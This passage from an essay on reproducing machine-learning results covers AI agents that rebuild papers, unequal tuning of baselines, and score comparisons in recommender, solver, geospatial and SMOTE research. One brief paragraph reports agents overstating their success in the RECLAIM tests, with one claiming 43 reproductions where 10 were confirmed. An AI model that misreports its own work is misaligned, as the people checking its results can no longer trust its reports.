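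The organisers' rules were looser than those of *RECLAIM*. In *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's guide for the agents, the organisers asked for an attempt even when there was no code, data or trained model. Under Hugging Face's rules for participants, fully reproducing or refuting a claim earned two points, and a "toy-scale" test, such as one on a fraction of the data, earned one. Participants could replace an expensive commercial model with a similar open one, as long as the model wasn't the point of the paper. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some refutations turned out to be wrong.

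SAI's audit of the ICML oral papers was smaller and stricter. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that 104 of the 168 papers had open code and that SAI completed 105 reproductions. SAI confirmed more than 80% of the claims for only eight papers. 程 also gives eight, but out of the 92 papers with at least five claims to check. The median cost of reproducing a whole paper was about $8,900, and 17 papers would cost over $100,000 each. *RECLAIM*'s runs cost about $12 each, because it needed only one small experiment from each paper and most failed runs stopped early.

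| Test | What the agent could use | What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, 2025 | The paper, without the authors' code | Checklist items met after running the new code | 21.0% |
| PaperBench Code-Dev | The paper, without the authors' code | Checklist items about the code, which nobody runs | 43.4% (2025), 93.0% (2026) |
| *RECLAIM* | The paper and everything released | Papers where the agent matched one chosen number | 41%, 27% and 15% |
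| ICML event | Anything available, including substitute models | Papers with all claims, or at least one, confirmed | 12% and 51% |
| SAI audit | The paper and any released code | Papers with over 80% of claims confirmed | 8 papers |

The 93% and the 15% don't contradict each other, because the same work can be graded differently in each evaluation. If an agent writes a method correctly but trains it on a tenth of the data and gets a lower score than the paper reports, it could get nearly full marks on Code-Dev and half marks for that claim at the ICML event, while *RECLAIM* would count it as a failure.

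None of these tests covers the last part of team A's job, which is to convert a hospital's records and retune the method on them. They all stop at the published result, so they don't measure whether an agent would notice the wrong glucose unit.

### A time budget for five competitors

Suppose all five of team A's competitors have public data, but only three have public code. For each competitor, the budget below allows the full 40 hours to get it working on its published data, one day to convert the hospital's records, and another day to set up and check the tuning. The two one-day figures are guesses.

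| Task | Three with code | Two without code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the published score (40 hours each) | 120 hours | 80 hours | 200 hours |
| Convert the hospital's records (8 hours each) | 24 hours | 16 hours | 40 hours |
| Set up and check the tuning (8 hours each) | 24 hours | 16 hours | 40 hours |
| Total | 168 hours | 112 hours | 280 hours |

That is seven weeks for one person working 40 focused hours a week, which few people manage, or 11 weeks at 25 hours. The team could save some time on the second row, because competitors built for the same public dataset can share most of the conversion.

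Computer time is cheap by comparison, at least for models of this size. If the team tries 100 settings for each of five competitors and each setting takes an hour on a GPU, it needs 500 GPU-hours. That costs $1,000 at the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume for a fast GPU.

Seven weeks probably won't be enough to get all five competitors working. At Gundersen and colleagues' rates, team A can expect to reproduce about 3.2 of the five, at least partly (3 × 6/7 + 2 × 1/3). The chance of getting all five is about 7% ((6/7)³ × (1/3)²), and the chance that both competitors without code fail is 44%. These figures treat the five attempts as independent, and they are uncertain because the rates come from a study of 22 papers. If the two rebuilds took as long as the student projects, they alone would need between 416 and 832 hours.

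An agent can shorten the list of competitors to rebuild before the team starts. One attempt at each competitor would cost about $60 at *RECLAIM*'s average. At the best success rates for papers without weights, the team could expect about one of the five to work straight away (3 × 0.27 + 2 × 0.15 ≈ 1.1). Partial successes would also save time, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash at least partly succeeded on 22 of 33 papers with code but no weights.

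Someone on the team still has to check the agent's work, because the agent's own report is unreliable. In *RECLAIM*, agents reported success in 128 runs, and the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes but had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, with 19 reported and 27 confirmed.

The hospital's records limit which agent the team can use, because many of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers. An agent using one of those models would send the contents of any patient file it opened outside the hospital. The team can instead use any agent on the public data and then bring the finished code into the hospital. It could also run an open model on the hospital's own computers for the conversion. Three of the four models in *RECLAIM*, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ran on the researchers' own cluster.

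## Are rebuilt competitors given a fair chance?

Suppose team A gets all five competing methods running inside the Shanghai hospital, and each one reproduces its published score on public data. The comparison can still be unfair, because a method's score depends on how long somebody searches for good settings. Team A has probably spent months tuning its own model and perhaps an afternoon on each of the others. This needn't be dishonest, since people know their own method best and investigate a bad score more urgently when it comes from their own model.

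### Fifty tries against five

Take two methods that are equally good. For each, the AUROC averages 0.740 over all sensible settings and varies from one setting to the next with a standard deviation of 0.010, or one point. A team that picks one setting at random can expect 0.740. A team that tries several and keeps the best can expect more. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gains are:

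| Settings tried | Expected best score, in points above the average | Expected lead of a rival with 50 tries, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | −0.3 |

(The last column uses unrounded figures.)

If team A tries 50 settings for its own model and five for the competitor, it can expect scores of about 0.762 and 0.752, a lead of about one point for a method that is no better. Najafi and colleagues' lead over their own matched baseline was half a point.

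Researchers usually search for settings more efficiently than by picking at random, and a method's default settings are usually better than a random draw, so the exact figures will differ. But the first few tries bring most of the gain, so a competitor is at the greatest disadvantage when the researchers comparing their method with it hardly tune it at all.

These gains are on the validation set, where the team chooses the winner. How much of them carries over to the test set depends on why the scores differ. If some settings really suit the patients better, the whole gain carries over. If the scores differ only because of luck, such as which patients happened to be in the validation set, the chosen setting is no better than average and the gain disappears. Most cases lie in between:

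expected gain on the test set = R × expected gain on the validation set

R is the share of the variance in validation scores that comes from real differences between settings. With R = 0.5, team A's false lead shrinks from 1.1 points to about 0.5. R is lowest when the validation set is small or training is unstable. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) found in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* that which settings look best can depend strongly on the random seed used for tuning.

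A team that chooses its settings on the test set keeps the whole gain in its published score, whatever R is.

When a dataset is private, readers can't tune the competitor properly themselves and check whether the new method still leads, as they could with public data. If a team reports a score of 0.752 for a competitor after five tuning attempts on a hospital's private data, nobody outside the hospital can try a sixth. Readers often can't see what the team tried either. According to *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026), only 12.2% of the clinical prediction studies it examined had accessible code.

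Almost all the evidence on unequal tuning comes from papers that use public data. Researchers who use private data have the same incentives and are less likely to be contradicted, so they probably tune their baselines no better, but outsiders can't check this.

### Recommender systems

The best-documented field is recommender systems. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural-network recommenders from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, and got seven working. They then ran simple older methods on the same data, trying 35 settings for each. One of these methods was ItemKNN, which suggests items similar to those a user already liked.

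Simple methods often outperformed six of the seven neural methods. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) extended this work in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* and found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 neural ones.

The paper on CMN, one of the seven methods, reported the best settings for CMN but not how its competitors were tuned, and its version of ItemKNN lacked one of the usual settings. CMN beat every competitor in that paper. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues restored the missing setting and tried 35 combinations of settings, ItemKNN beat CMN on data from the image-sharing site Pinterest, with a hit rate of 69.7% against 68.7%. They also found that the code for two of the other methods used the test set to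 decide how long to train.

Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, showed that an older method can be underrated for years on a popular public benchmark. MovieLens 10M is a set of ten million film ratings, and researchers score a method by its typical error in predicting them. Five years of new methods had brought the best reported error down to 0.7634. Papers reported an error of 0.8197 for an older method, Bayesian matrix factorisation. Rendle and colleagues set it up carefully and got 0.7633, slightly better than any of the new methods. With refinements known for almost a decade, they reached 0.7485.

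This had gone unnoticed despite the usual safeguards of public data and a simple protocol. One paper even reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for its result with the old method, which made the lead over that method look highly significant. But a standard deviation measures how much the score varies within one set-up, not whether the set-up is any good.

Rendle and colleagues contrast this with the Netflix Prize, a contest that ended in 2009, in which entrants tried to predict film ratings. Entrants were judged on their error regardless of method, so people kept rerunning old methods. On one part of the contest data, the reported error of plain matrix factorisation fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985 because people ran the same method better. The leading entries improved by about as much in the year to 2008.

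Koren had developed some of the refinements himself, so he brought unusual expertise to tuning the old methods. The results show that the published ranking depended on who had run each method. They don't prove that the old methods are better, because Rendle and colleagues didn't retune the newer ones, which they accept might also improve.

These warnings didn't end the practice. In *Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models*, Shehzad and Jannach (2023) read 21 papers from 2022 and found only two that fully documented the tuning of every method. They also tuned seven neural models on three datasets, with 10 to 50 tries each, and compared them with the same seven models at arbitrary settings. On every dataset, the worst tuned model beat the best untuned one. A researcher could therefore have made any of the seven appear to beat the other six by tuning only that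 one. Arbitrary settings are probably harsher than the defaults most researchers would use, so this is an extreme case.

Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, tested five models that try to infer what a user wants at the moment. All five had appeared in leading conferences or journals since 2020. For each model, at least one well-tuned traditional method performed better.

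In response, the RecSys conference introduced a track for reproducibility papers in 2020, which grew from two papers that year to 22 in 2025. In *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, Said and Bellogín (2026) credit this work with better documentation but find that it mostly relies on the same few datasets and evaluation protocols as the rest of the field.

### Solvers for physical equations

A baseline can be weak in a different way when a paper claims that its method is faster. Engineers simulate fluids by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure change over space and time. A standard solver divides space into a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the answer faster.

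McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, set two rules for comparing a machine-learning solver with a standard one. The two solvers must be equally accurate or take equally long, and the standard solver must be an efficient one for the equation being solved. Authors often broke the first rule by timing their network against the highly accurate solver that had produced its training data. That solver could have run much faster on a coarser grid, with some loss of accuracy, but they kept the grid they had used to produce the data.

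McGreivy and Hakim found that 60 of 76 articles (79%) claiming to beat a standard solver broke at least one rule for fair comparison. They then redid ten results with stronger baselines. The standard solver won in seven, including one where a claimed 24-fold speed-up became a tenfold slowdown. The network stayed ahead in the other three, but in two of those a claimed thousandfold speed-up shrank to sevenfold.

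The 79% figure depends on the judgement of two specialists, though they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure. The seven-out-of-ten result is a poor estimate for the whole field because they mainly chose highly cited articles on simple one- and two-dimensional problems. They also stopped collecting articles in April 2023. They attribute the weak baselines partly to a lack of expertise, since even people who have spent years developing solvers find it hard to predict which one will be fastest on a given equation.

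### Language models and the science journals

With language models, the baseline is sometimes the same model before extra training. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers whose authors claimed that reinforcement learning had improved models' reasoning. The replicators saw no improvement, because the papers' scores for the original models were well below those others had already reported. Stoltz and colleagues suggest that such gaps could come from the wording of the prompt, the limit on text length or the software that extracts the answer. Few people would think of adjusting these settings as tuning.

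The broadest test of simple baselines is Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*. They took 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had introduced a deep-learning model. They then had an AI model, Claude Opus 5, write a baseline for each task in a single script that could run for at most 30 minutes, without a graphics processor or pretrained weights. They measured its strength as

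(baseline's score − trivial score) / (deep-learning score − trivial score)

where the trivial score comes from a rule such as always predicting the average. Zero means that the baseline is no better than the trivial rule, and one means that it matches the published model. Claude made five attempts at each task, and Ellington and colleagues took the median, so a single lucky attempt couldn't decide the result.

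The automatic baseline matched or beat the published deep-learning model in 12 of the 36 studies. In the other 24, the published model stayed ahead, often by a small margin. The baseline's median strength was 95.5%, but its average was 85.7% because it did badly on a few tasks.

Not all the baselines were simple. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees and 47 used PyTorch, software for building neural networks. For most tasks, the agent could also read the published score, which gave it a target, and it may have seen some of the papers in training. Ellington and colleagues compared its results with the published scores and didn't rerun the deep-learning models. Their result shows that a strong baseline now takes little effort to produce. It doesn't show that the original researchers tuned their baselines badly, or that a third of such papers are worthless,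 since a model can have other uses.

### Can authors afford to tune everything?

Tuning every method equally can cost too much. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues noted in 2019 that tuning a neural recommender could take days or weeks, even on small datasets and with graphics processors (GPUs). Team A's $1,000 estimate for tuning its five competitors assumed an hour per setting. If each setting took a day, testing 50 settings for each of six methods, including Team A's own, would take 300 GPU-days and cost about $14,400.

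Authors who lack the computing time to tune every method as much as their own can tune their own less. If team A tries five settings for every method, its false lead of 1.1 points disappears. The result then holds only for light tuning, because some methods need more tuning than others. Suppose a simple method's settings score two points higher on average than a complex method's, but the complex method's scores vary twice as much (a standard deviation of two points against one). With five tries each, the simple method leads by about 0.8 points, but with 50 tries each, the complex one leads by about 0.2. Both comparisons are fair, and a paper that reports both is more useful than one that reports only one.

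Papers on recommenders give fairly consistent advice on how much tuning is enough. *Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022) recommends trying at least 40 settings with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next one. The benchmark in *Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* (2022) used 20 to 50 tries per model, though further tuning might still have improved some of the older methods. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) recommends that a baseline ideally get the same attention as the new method.

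Simple baselines have few settings, so the work of tuning is a poor excuse for skipping them. LACE has no settings, and EASE, a linear recommender, has only one that matters. Shehzad and Jannach calculated that EASE would have beaten all seven of their tuned neural models on all three datasets.

### Is the best published score the right target?

One way to detect a badly tuned baseline is to check whether another paper has already published a better score for it. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) did this for graph learning, where models learn from networks such as molecules or web links. A language model extracted 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one result was significantly worse than a score another paper had already reported for the same method on the same dataset.

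In 38.5% of cases, using the better published value would have moved the method at least halfway to the best known score on that dataset. On Peptides-struct, a dataset of molecules, a simple older design called GCN now ranks among the best methods, although the benchmark's creators had reported a much lower score for it. That low score made newer designs look like a bigger advance than they were.

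The 67.1% probably overstates how many papers have a badly tuned baseline. One false alarm is enough to flag a paper, and Ritzert didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Even if only 3.5% of comparisons were false alarms, a paper with 30 comparisons would have about a two-in-three chance of being flagged. Ritzert also counted any difference as significant when neither paper gave a standard deviation. A better guide is the 16.8% of individual results that fell significantly below an earlier one.

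Even that figure assumes the best earlier score is the correct one, when it may come from a lucky run. According to the table at the start of this section, the best of 20 equally careful attempts should score 1.9 standard deviations above the average. Some methods' scores also vary a lot between identical runs. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reports that one recommender, run repeatedly with the same settings, scored between 0.1211 and 0.1275, a spread of about 5%. An author could therefore rerun it once, correctly, and get 0.1211.

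The better score may also come from an incompatible setup. Ritzert matched methods by name and acknowledges that the leaderboard may combine results from different protocols. In recommender research, Shehzad and colleagues reran the published code for the KGIN model on music data and got a recall more than twice the published figure. The released training and test files overlapped for 17,290 of 23,566 users, so many of the test answers were in the training data. A later team that removed the overlap would correctly report a lower score, but an automatic check might attribute that score to poor tuning.

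If a rebuilt competitor scores below its best published result, readers have reason to ask whether it was tested fairly. The authors can check by running it on the published data under the original protocol several times and reporting the average.

### What a reader can check

A stated tuning budget for every method, including the paper's own, is the most useful thing to look for. The paper should list the settings searched, the number of combinations tried and the values chosen. Using the same values for several different datasets is a bad sign, and so is fixing a setting for every method in the name of fairness. The KGIN paper, for example, fixes the embedding size (the length of the list of numbers that represents each user or item) at 64 for all methods "for a fair comparison". Shehzad and colleagues call this a mistake because the best size differs between methods. A chosen value at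 the edge of the searched range also suggests that the search stopped too early.

Readers should also look for a simple baseline. For a readmission model, that means the LACE score and preferably gradient-boosted trees with the same inputs as the new model. If authors compare a neural network only with other neural networks, all of them may be worse than a 20-year-old method.

A third check is whether the rebuilt competitor matched its published score on public data. This exposes faulty copies, which are common. *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility* (Hidasi and Czapp, 2023) examined six unofficial versions of GRU4Rec, a popular recommender that Hidasi helped create. None had all the original's features, and most had bugs. The version in Microsoft's collection of recommenders was a different algorithm with the same name.

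Matching a published score doesn't show that the authors tuned the competitor well for the new data. The same audit reproduced two recommenders' published scores to four decimal places, but it also found that the tuning software had ignored the list of learning rates it was supposed to try. (The learning rate controls how far a model adjusts at each step of training.) Every run had used the default rate, so the rerun repeated the same faulty search.

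Finally, readers can check whether the team that rebuilt a competitor consulted the people who made it. Rendle and colleagues point out that a method may depend on steps that an expert thinks too trivial to publish, such as shuffling the training data or stopping training early. McGreivy and Hakim likewise advise authors who are unsure of the best baseline to talk to specialists. The competitor's developers want their method to do well, so they are good at spotting neglect. They can suggest settings and read a tuning log without seeing any patient records. They don't always answer. Shehzad and colleagues wrote to the developers of two models about scores they couldn't reproduce, without success. If the developers don't answer, the team can say that it asked and publish its questions with the settings it used.

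## What does testing the new method on published data settle?

Team A can avoid rebuilding competing models by testing its own model on a public dataset for which their scores are already published. It then copies those scores and reports its own beside them.

Copying competitors' published scores saves most of the seven weeks that the team would need to get five competitors working. It also removes the suspicion that the team tuned them poorly, because each method's inventors tuned it themselves and wanted it to do well. The team can also include methods whose code nobody has released.

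### What team A needs

To compare a new model fairly with Najafi and colleagues' AUROC of 0.741 on MIMIC-IV, a team needs the same 422,622 admissions, definition of readmission and metric. It also needs to know which patients were in the test set. If it has to draw its own random fifth of the patients, chance alone could put the AUROCs of two equally good models about 0.006 apart, which is more than Najafi and colleagues' lead over their own matched baseline.

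Scores on smaller test sets are noisier. Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *geo-eval-harness*, tested 100 image models on public satellite and aerial datasets. The typical 95% margin of error was 0.7 points on a dataset with 5,400 test images and 3.0 points on one with 993.

Public datasets also sometimes lack the inputs that the new method uses. The model TESSERA, for example, reads a series of satellite observations of the same spot over time. Lehmann and colleagues couldn't test it because their public datasets contain only single-date images.

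Older methods, too, cannot always run on public datasets. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Plasticity-Inspired Multimodal Foundation Model for Earth Observation*, compared their model, DOFA, with earlier ones on six public datasets where the task is to mark out regions of an image. CROMA, an earlier model built for optical and radar data from particular satellites, could run on only two of the six. Results tables in this field therefore have many gaps. *GeoSANE* (2026) compares a new model with eight earlier ones on ten datasets, but 44 of the 80 cells for the earlier models are blank. The new model's biggest lead, 4.5 points, is on a dataset where only two earlier models have results.

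If public data lacks some of a method's inputs, a team can still run the method on the rest, but the score then measures only a reduced version of it. Lehmann and colleagues found that the OlmoEarth family of models scored 5.1 to 12.9 points higher with all the satellite's colour bands than with only red, green and blue, so a benchmark of ordinary colour images would make these models look much worse than they are. Likewise, if team A's model relied on nurses' notes in Chinese, it would have to do without them on MIMIC-IV, where the notes are in English.

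### Is there a shared dataset to copy from?

Geospatial foundation models, such as DOFA, CROMA and OlmoEarth, learn general features from a huge number of satellite or aerial images, and users then adapt them to tasks like mapping crops or floods. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) examined 152 papers on these models from 2019 to 2025 and concluded that nobody can tell from the papers which model is best. Two AI models extracted the datasets, scores and protocols from each paper, and one of the researchers checked the cases where separate passes disagreed.

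Copying an earlier method's published score is often the only quick way to compare against it in this field, because 59 of the 152 papers (39%) released no trained weights. But there is often no score to copy, because the papers used 401 different benchmarks, and the three most popular accounted for only 10.6% of the 1,046 evaluations. Of the 143 papers counted here, 50 (35%) used none of the ten most popular benchmarks. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025.

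Part of that rise probably comes from growth in the number of papers, and other researchers have had little time to adopt a benchmark from 2025. A paper that uses none of the ten most popular benchmarks may also share a less popular one with its closest competitor. Still, Corley and colleagues found no sign that researchers are settling on a common set as the field matures. A measure of how far papers concentrate on a few benchmarks has not steadily increased since 2023.

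A team that relies on published scores may have to run its model on five datasets to compare it with five competitors. It would then have five separate comparisons and no dataset on which all six models have a score.

### Same model, same dataset, different score

Even when several papers report a score for the same model on the same dataset, the scores may differ. Corley and colleagues collected 11,488 results and found 252 cases where at least two papers reported results for the same model, dataset, metric and type of protocol.

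| Gap between the highest and lowest reported score | Cases | Share of the 252 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 points | 47 | 18.7% |
| At least 10 points | 18 | 7.1% |
| More than 20 points | 6 | 2.4% |

The median gap was only 0.1 points, but some of the agreement probably comes from copying. If one team measures a score and three others copy it, four papers agree although only one experiment took place. Corley and colleagues warn about this, using a model called Scale-MAE as an example. Seven papers report its accuracy on one dataset, with scores from 78.0% to 95.7%. Several of them print the same score, but that doesn't show that each team ran the experiment.

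Some of the large gaps may come from misread protocols. Five people independently checked the extracted information for 37 papers. They agreed in 96% of judgements about which benchmarks a paper used, but in only 68% of judgements about a sampled result. Most disagreements about results concerned the protocol or the amount of training data, and few concerned the score itself. So the 252 cases probably include some where the protocols weren't of the same type. But a team that copies a number has to read the protocol from the same text and can make the same mistake.

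The gaps also appear in papers from leading conferences and journals, where 21 of 106 shared results (20%) differed by at least five points.

### CROMA and the cashew plantations

One of the largest gaps between reported scores is for CROMA on m-Cashew-Plantation, a set of satellite images in which a model has to mark out cashew plantations. The metric, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the area where the prediction and the truth overlap divided by the total area that either covers, calculated for each type of land and then averaged. Xiong and colleagues reported 30.1 for CROMA, while the developers of another model reported 62.2 for it.

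Corley and colleagues put both results in the same protocol category, in which researchers leave the pretrained model unchanged and train only a small network on top of it. Both papers name the same type of small network, UPerNet, but neither gives enough detail to explain the 32-point gap.

Papers often leave out details that can matter this much. For example, satellite images come as separate colour bands, and datasets store them in different orders. A model that learned with red first will still run if it receives blue first, but it will treat blue as red. Lehmann and colleagues measured the effect of several other choices by changing one at a time:

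| Choice | Average effect on the score | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Classify with a trained linear model instead of by the most similar training images | 15.3 points | not given |
| Scale the inputs with the statistics from the model's own pretraining instead of the new dataset's | 1.8 points | 37.5 points |
| Enlarge the images from 224 to 512 pixels (one land-cover dataset) | 3.0 points | 7.0 points |
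| Tune the strength of regularisation instead of using the software's default | 1.6 points | 7.8 points |

None of these measurements was made with CROMA on the cashew images, so they show only that such a choice could have a large enough effect to explain the gap.

Random variation is a less likely explanation. Corley and colleagues estimate that repeated runs usually vary by about one point, which may be too low for this kind of task. In *GeoCrossBench* (2025), which uses its own altered version of the cashew data, CROMA averaged 23.65 over five runs with a standard deviation of 5.17. Variation that large could produce some of the five-point gaps in the audit, but it would be unlikely to produce a 32-point gap.

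The paper that reports the higher score for CROMA also reports the highest scores for two other models on the same images, which may help explain the gap between the CROMA scores.

| Model | Lowest reported mIoU | Highest reported mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| CROMA | 30.1 | 62.2 |
| DOFA | 27.7 | 53.9 |
| Satlas | 25.1 | 49.1 |

Each of the highest scores is about double the lowest, so something in that paper's set-up probably raised every model's score. But it didn't raise them all equally. In Xiong and colleagues' paper, the version of DOFA closest in size to CROMA scored 48.3, 18 points ahead of CROMA, while in the other paper CROMA was eight points ahead of DOFA.

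Suppose a new model scores 45 on these images. Its developers can truthfully report that it beats CROMA by 15 points if they copy CROMA's score from Xiong and colleagues, or that it loses by 17 if they copy the score from the other paper. To know which is closer to the truth, they would have to run CROMA with the same set-up as their own model.

### One name for several datasets

A copied number can also belong to different data with the same name. Much of the evidence for this comes from research on unbalanced data, where one outcome is much rarer than the other, as with readmissions. SMOTE, a popular method from 2002, makes up extra examples of the rare outcome. It takes a real example x and one of its five nearest neighbours y with the same outcome, and creates

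new example = x + λ(y − x)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The new example therefore lies somewhere on the line between the two real ones. Researchers have since proposed a great many variants.

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on SMOTE and related methods and recorded 1,756 uses of datasets. Of the 192 datasets whose size was reported in at least two papers, 90 appeared with more than one size. The thyroid dataset, for instance, had 7,200 cases in five papers and 720 in four.

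Papers that use the same dataset can also test different tasks. Many of these datasets have more than two classes, and researchers turn them into two-class problems by choosing which class to treat as rare and which others to keep. The public collection KEEL offers ready-made two-class versions. The review covers 14 versions of a yeast dataset, and the common class outnumbers the rare one by 2.5 to 1 in one version and by 41.4 to 1 in another. The classifier from the earlier example catches 80% of positive cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If those rates stayed the same, its F1 score would be 0.78 on the first version and 0.27 on the second. KEEL's file names identify the version, but a paper that gives only the name "Yeast" doesn't.

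Authors also often alter the published data. They did so in 347 of the 1,756 uses, and in 109 of these the paper left out something a reader would need to repeat the change. Nine papers altered a dataset called vehicle, and together they reported seven different combinations of total size and number of rare cases.

Metrics can also prevent a fair comparison. The 24 most recent studies in the review used 19 different combinations of metrics, so two papers on the same dataset may have no metric in common. Two of the 71 studies that Intharah and colleagues checked reported the average of sensitivity and specificity as AUC. This average is normally lower than the real AUROC for the same classifier, so a team that copied it as a baseline would be comparing its method against too low a score.

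### The new method gets more tries

Researchers who copy an earlier method's score from its paper can keep adjusting their own method while that score stays fixed. On public data they usually have the test answers too, so they can adjust their method until it scores higher. Intharah and colleagues found that in 35 of 71 studies (49%), authors had chosen their method's settings, or how much extra data to create, by looking at results on the evaluation data.

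A simple calculation shows what this can do. Suppose the versions a team tries are all as good as the competitor and their scores differ only by luck. If the team tries n versions on the test set and the copied score was the best of k tries, the chance that the team's best version wins is

n / (n + k)

With 20 tries against five, the new method wins 80% of the time. With 20 against one, it wins 95% of the time.

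Published comparisons of SMOTE variants seem biased toward the new method. New methods beat plain SMOTE in 79.0% of the 1,395 published comparisons that had a winner, and 68 of the 69 papers that proposed a method ranked their own as the best overall. Later methods could really be better than earlier ones, but Intharah and colleagues also cite an independent comparison of 85 SMOTE variants on 104 datasets, in which the best ones beat plain SMOTE by an average AUROC of only 0.003 to 0.009.

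Choosing convenient data doesn't seem to be the main cause. The new methods won slightly less often on data that their authors had altered or generated (75.3%) than on original data (80.1%).

### Marking each score as copied or re-run

Corley and colleagues propose that authors mark every baseline score in a results table as copied or re-run. For a copied score, they would name the source paper and its protocol. For a re-run score, they would give their settings and point out any large difference from the published score.

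Readers can't always tell where a paper's baseline scores came from. In one paper on a SMOTE variant, six columns of baseline scores are identical to those in another group's earlier paper on all nine datasets that the two papers share. The later paper mentions using the same datasets but doesn't mention copying the scores. Corley and colleagues found a paper whose scores for ResNet-50 match those from an earlier experiment with ResNet-18, a smaller network, and the papers don't show which network produced them.

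Marking where each number came from would take authors almost no effort, because they already know. The marks wouldn't make a mismatched comparison fair, but readers would know which protocols to check. Corley and colleagues consider a table unfair if its authors ran only the new method and copied every baseline result without notes on the protocol.

A re-run score may be no more accurate than a copied one. When the developers of several models reviewed Lehmann and colleagues' re-runs, they found mistakes in how the team had prepared the images, scaled the colour bands and extracted the features. But copying a score never reveals that the number is wrong. Intharah and colleagues had AI agents write five methods from their published descriptions and compare each method's result with a number in its paper. Two matched, one came close and the other two did neither.

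Team A can combine the two approaches by re-running just one competitor on the public data. If the result is close to the published score, the team has probably understood the protocol, and the other scores that the same authors measured under it become safer to copy. If the result is not close, the team has found a problem before publishing a misleading table. Re-running a competitor that has working code takes about a week.

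### The two options compared

| | Run the competitors on private data | Run the new method on published data |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Rebuild and tune every competitor | Match the data, split and protocol of each dataset |
| What a win shows | The new method beats the rebuilt competitor on these patients | The new method beats the competitor's published score on that dataset |
| Likeliest source of a false win | Too little tuning of the competitor | A mismatched protocol, or too many tries on the test set |
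| Comparing the models patient by patient | Possible | Possible only if the earlier authors released their predictions |
| Checking by outsiders | Impossible without access to the data | Possible if the new authors release their method |
| What stays unknown | Whether the lead holds elsewhere | Whether the method works on the team's own patients |

Testing a new method on published data does not show which part of the method improved the results. Of the 126 geospatial papers that named their pretraining data, 94 (75%) used a combination of data that no other paper used. A new model may therefore beat an old one because its design is better, or only because it learned from better images. To find out which, its developers would have to train both designs on the same images.

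A team that uses both options has a stronger case, because different mistakes produce a false win in each. If the team tunes a competitor badly on the Shanghai data, the score that the competitor's own developers measured on MIMIC-IV doesn't change. The Shanghai comparison is likewise unaffected if the team's protocol on MIMIC-IV doesn't match the developers' protocol. If each option had a 20% chance of producing a false win and the errors were independent, the chance of two false wins would be 4%. The real chance is higher, since the same people run both tests and want the same result. For example, they could tune the new method on the test data both times, which could inflate its scores in both tests.

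A model that beats earlier ones on the Shanghai hospital's data but loses to them on MIMIC-IV may suit that hospital's patients, or the earlier models may not have been tuned enough on the hospital's data. If it wins only on MIMIC-IV, its lead may come from the protocol or from repeated tries on the test set, and the hospital has little reason to use it.

The second option is also cheap for a team that has already done the first. To check its competitors' installations, team A had to reproduce their published scores, so it already has the public data, the splits and working protocols. It only has to convert the public records to a format that its own model can read, and train and tune the model on them. It then has scores for both models on both datasets. Suppose they are:

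| | Shanghai records | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Team A's model | 0.760 | 0.745 |
| Rebuilt competitor | 0.730 | 0.740 |
| Lead | 0.030 | 0.005 |

Outsiders with access to MIMIC-IV and team A's code can check the half-point lead. The other 2.5 points of the Shanghai lead appear only on the private records. Team A's model may suit those patients unusually well, or the competitor may have needed more tuning. Team A can find out by trying another 50 settings for the competitor on the Shanghai validation set and seeing whether the gap closes.

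## What happened when Google's chip-placement result was disputed?

In 2021 Google announced a machine-learning method for laying out computer chips and compared it with its rivals on confidential chip designs. Other researchers rebuilt the unreleased parts of the method and ran it on public designs, where it often lost to older methods. Google replied that this wasn't a test of its real method. The researchers then ran most of the experiments Google had said were missing.

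### Where to put the memory

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a computing core. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memory, and millions of logic gates called standard cells. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go. Bad placement makes the wires longer or too crowded, which wastes power and can make signals arrive late.

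Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, an article in *Nature*, used reinforcement learning. Their program puts the macros on a grid one at a time, and a simpler method then places the standard cells in clusters. The program gets a single score at the end, based on what both sides call the proxy cost:

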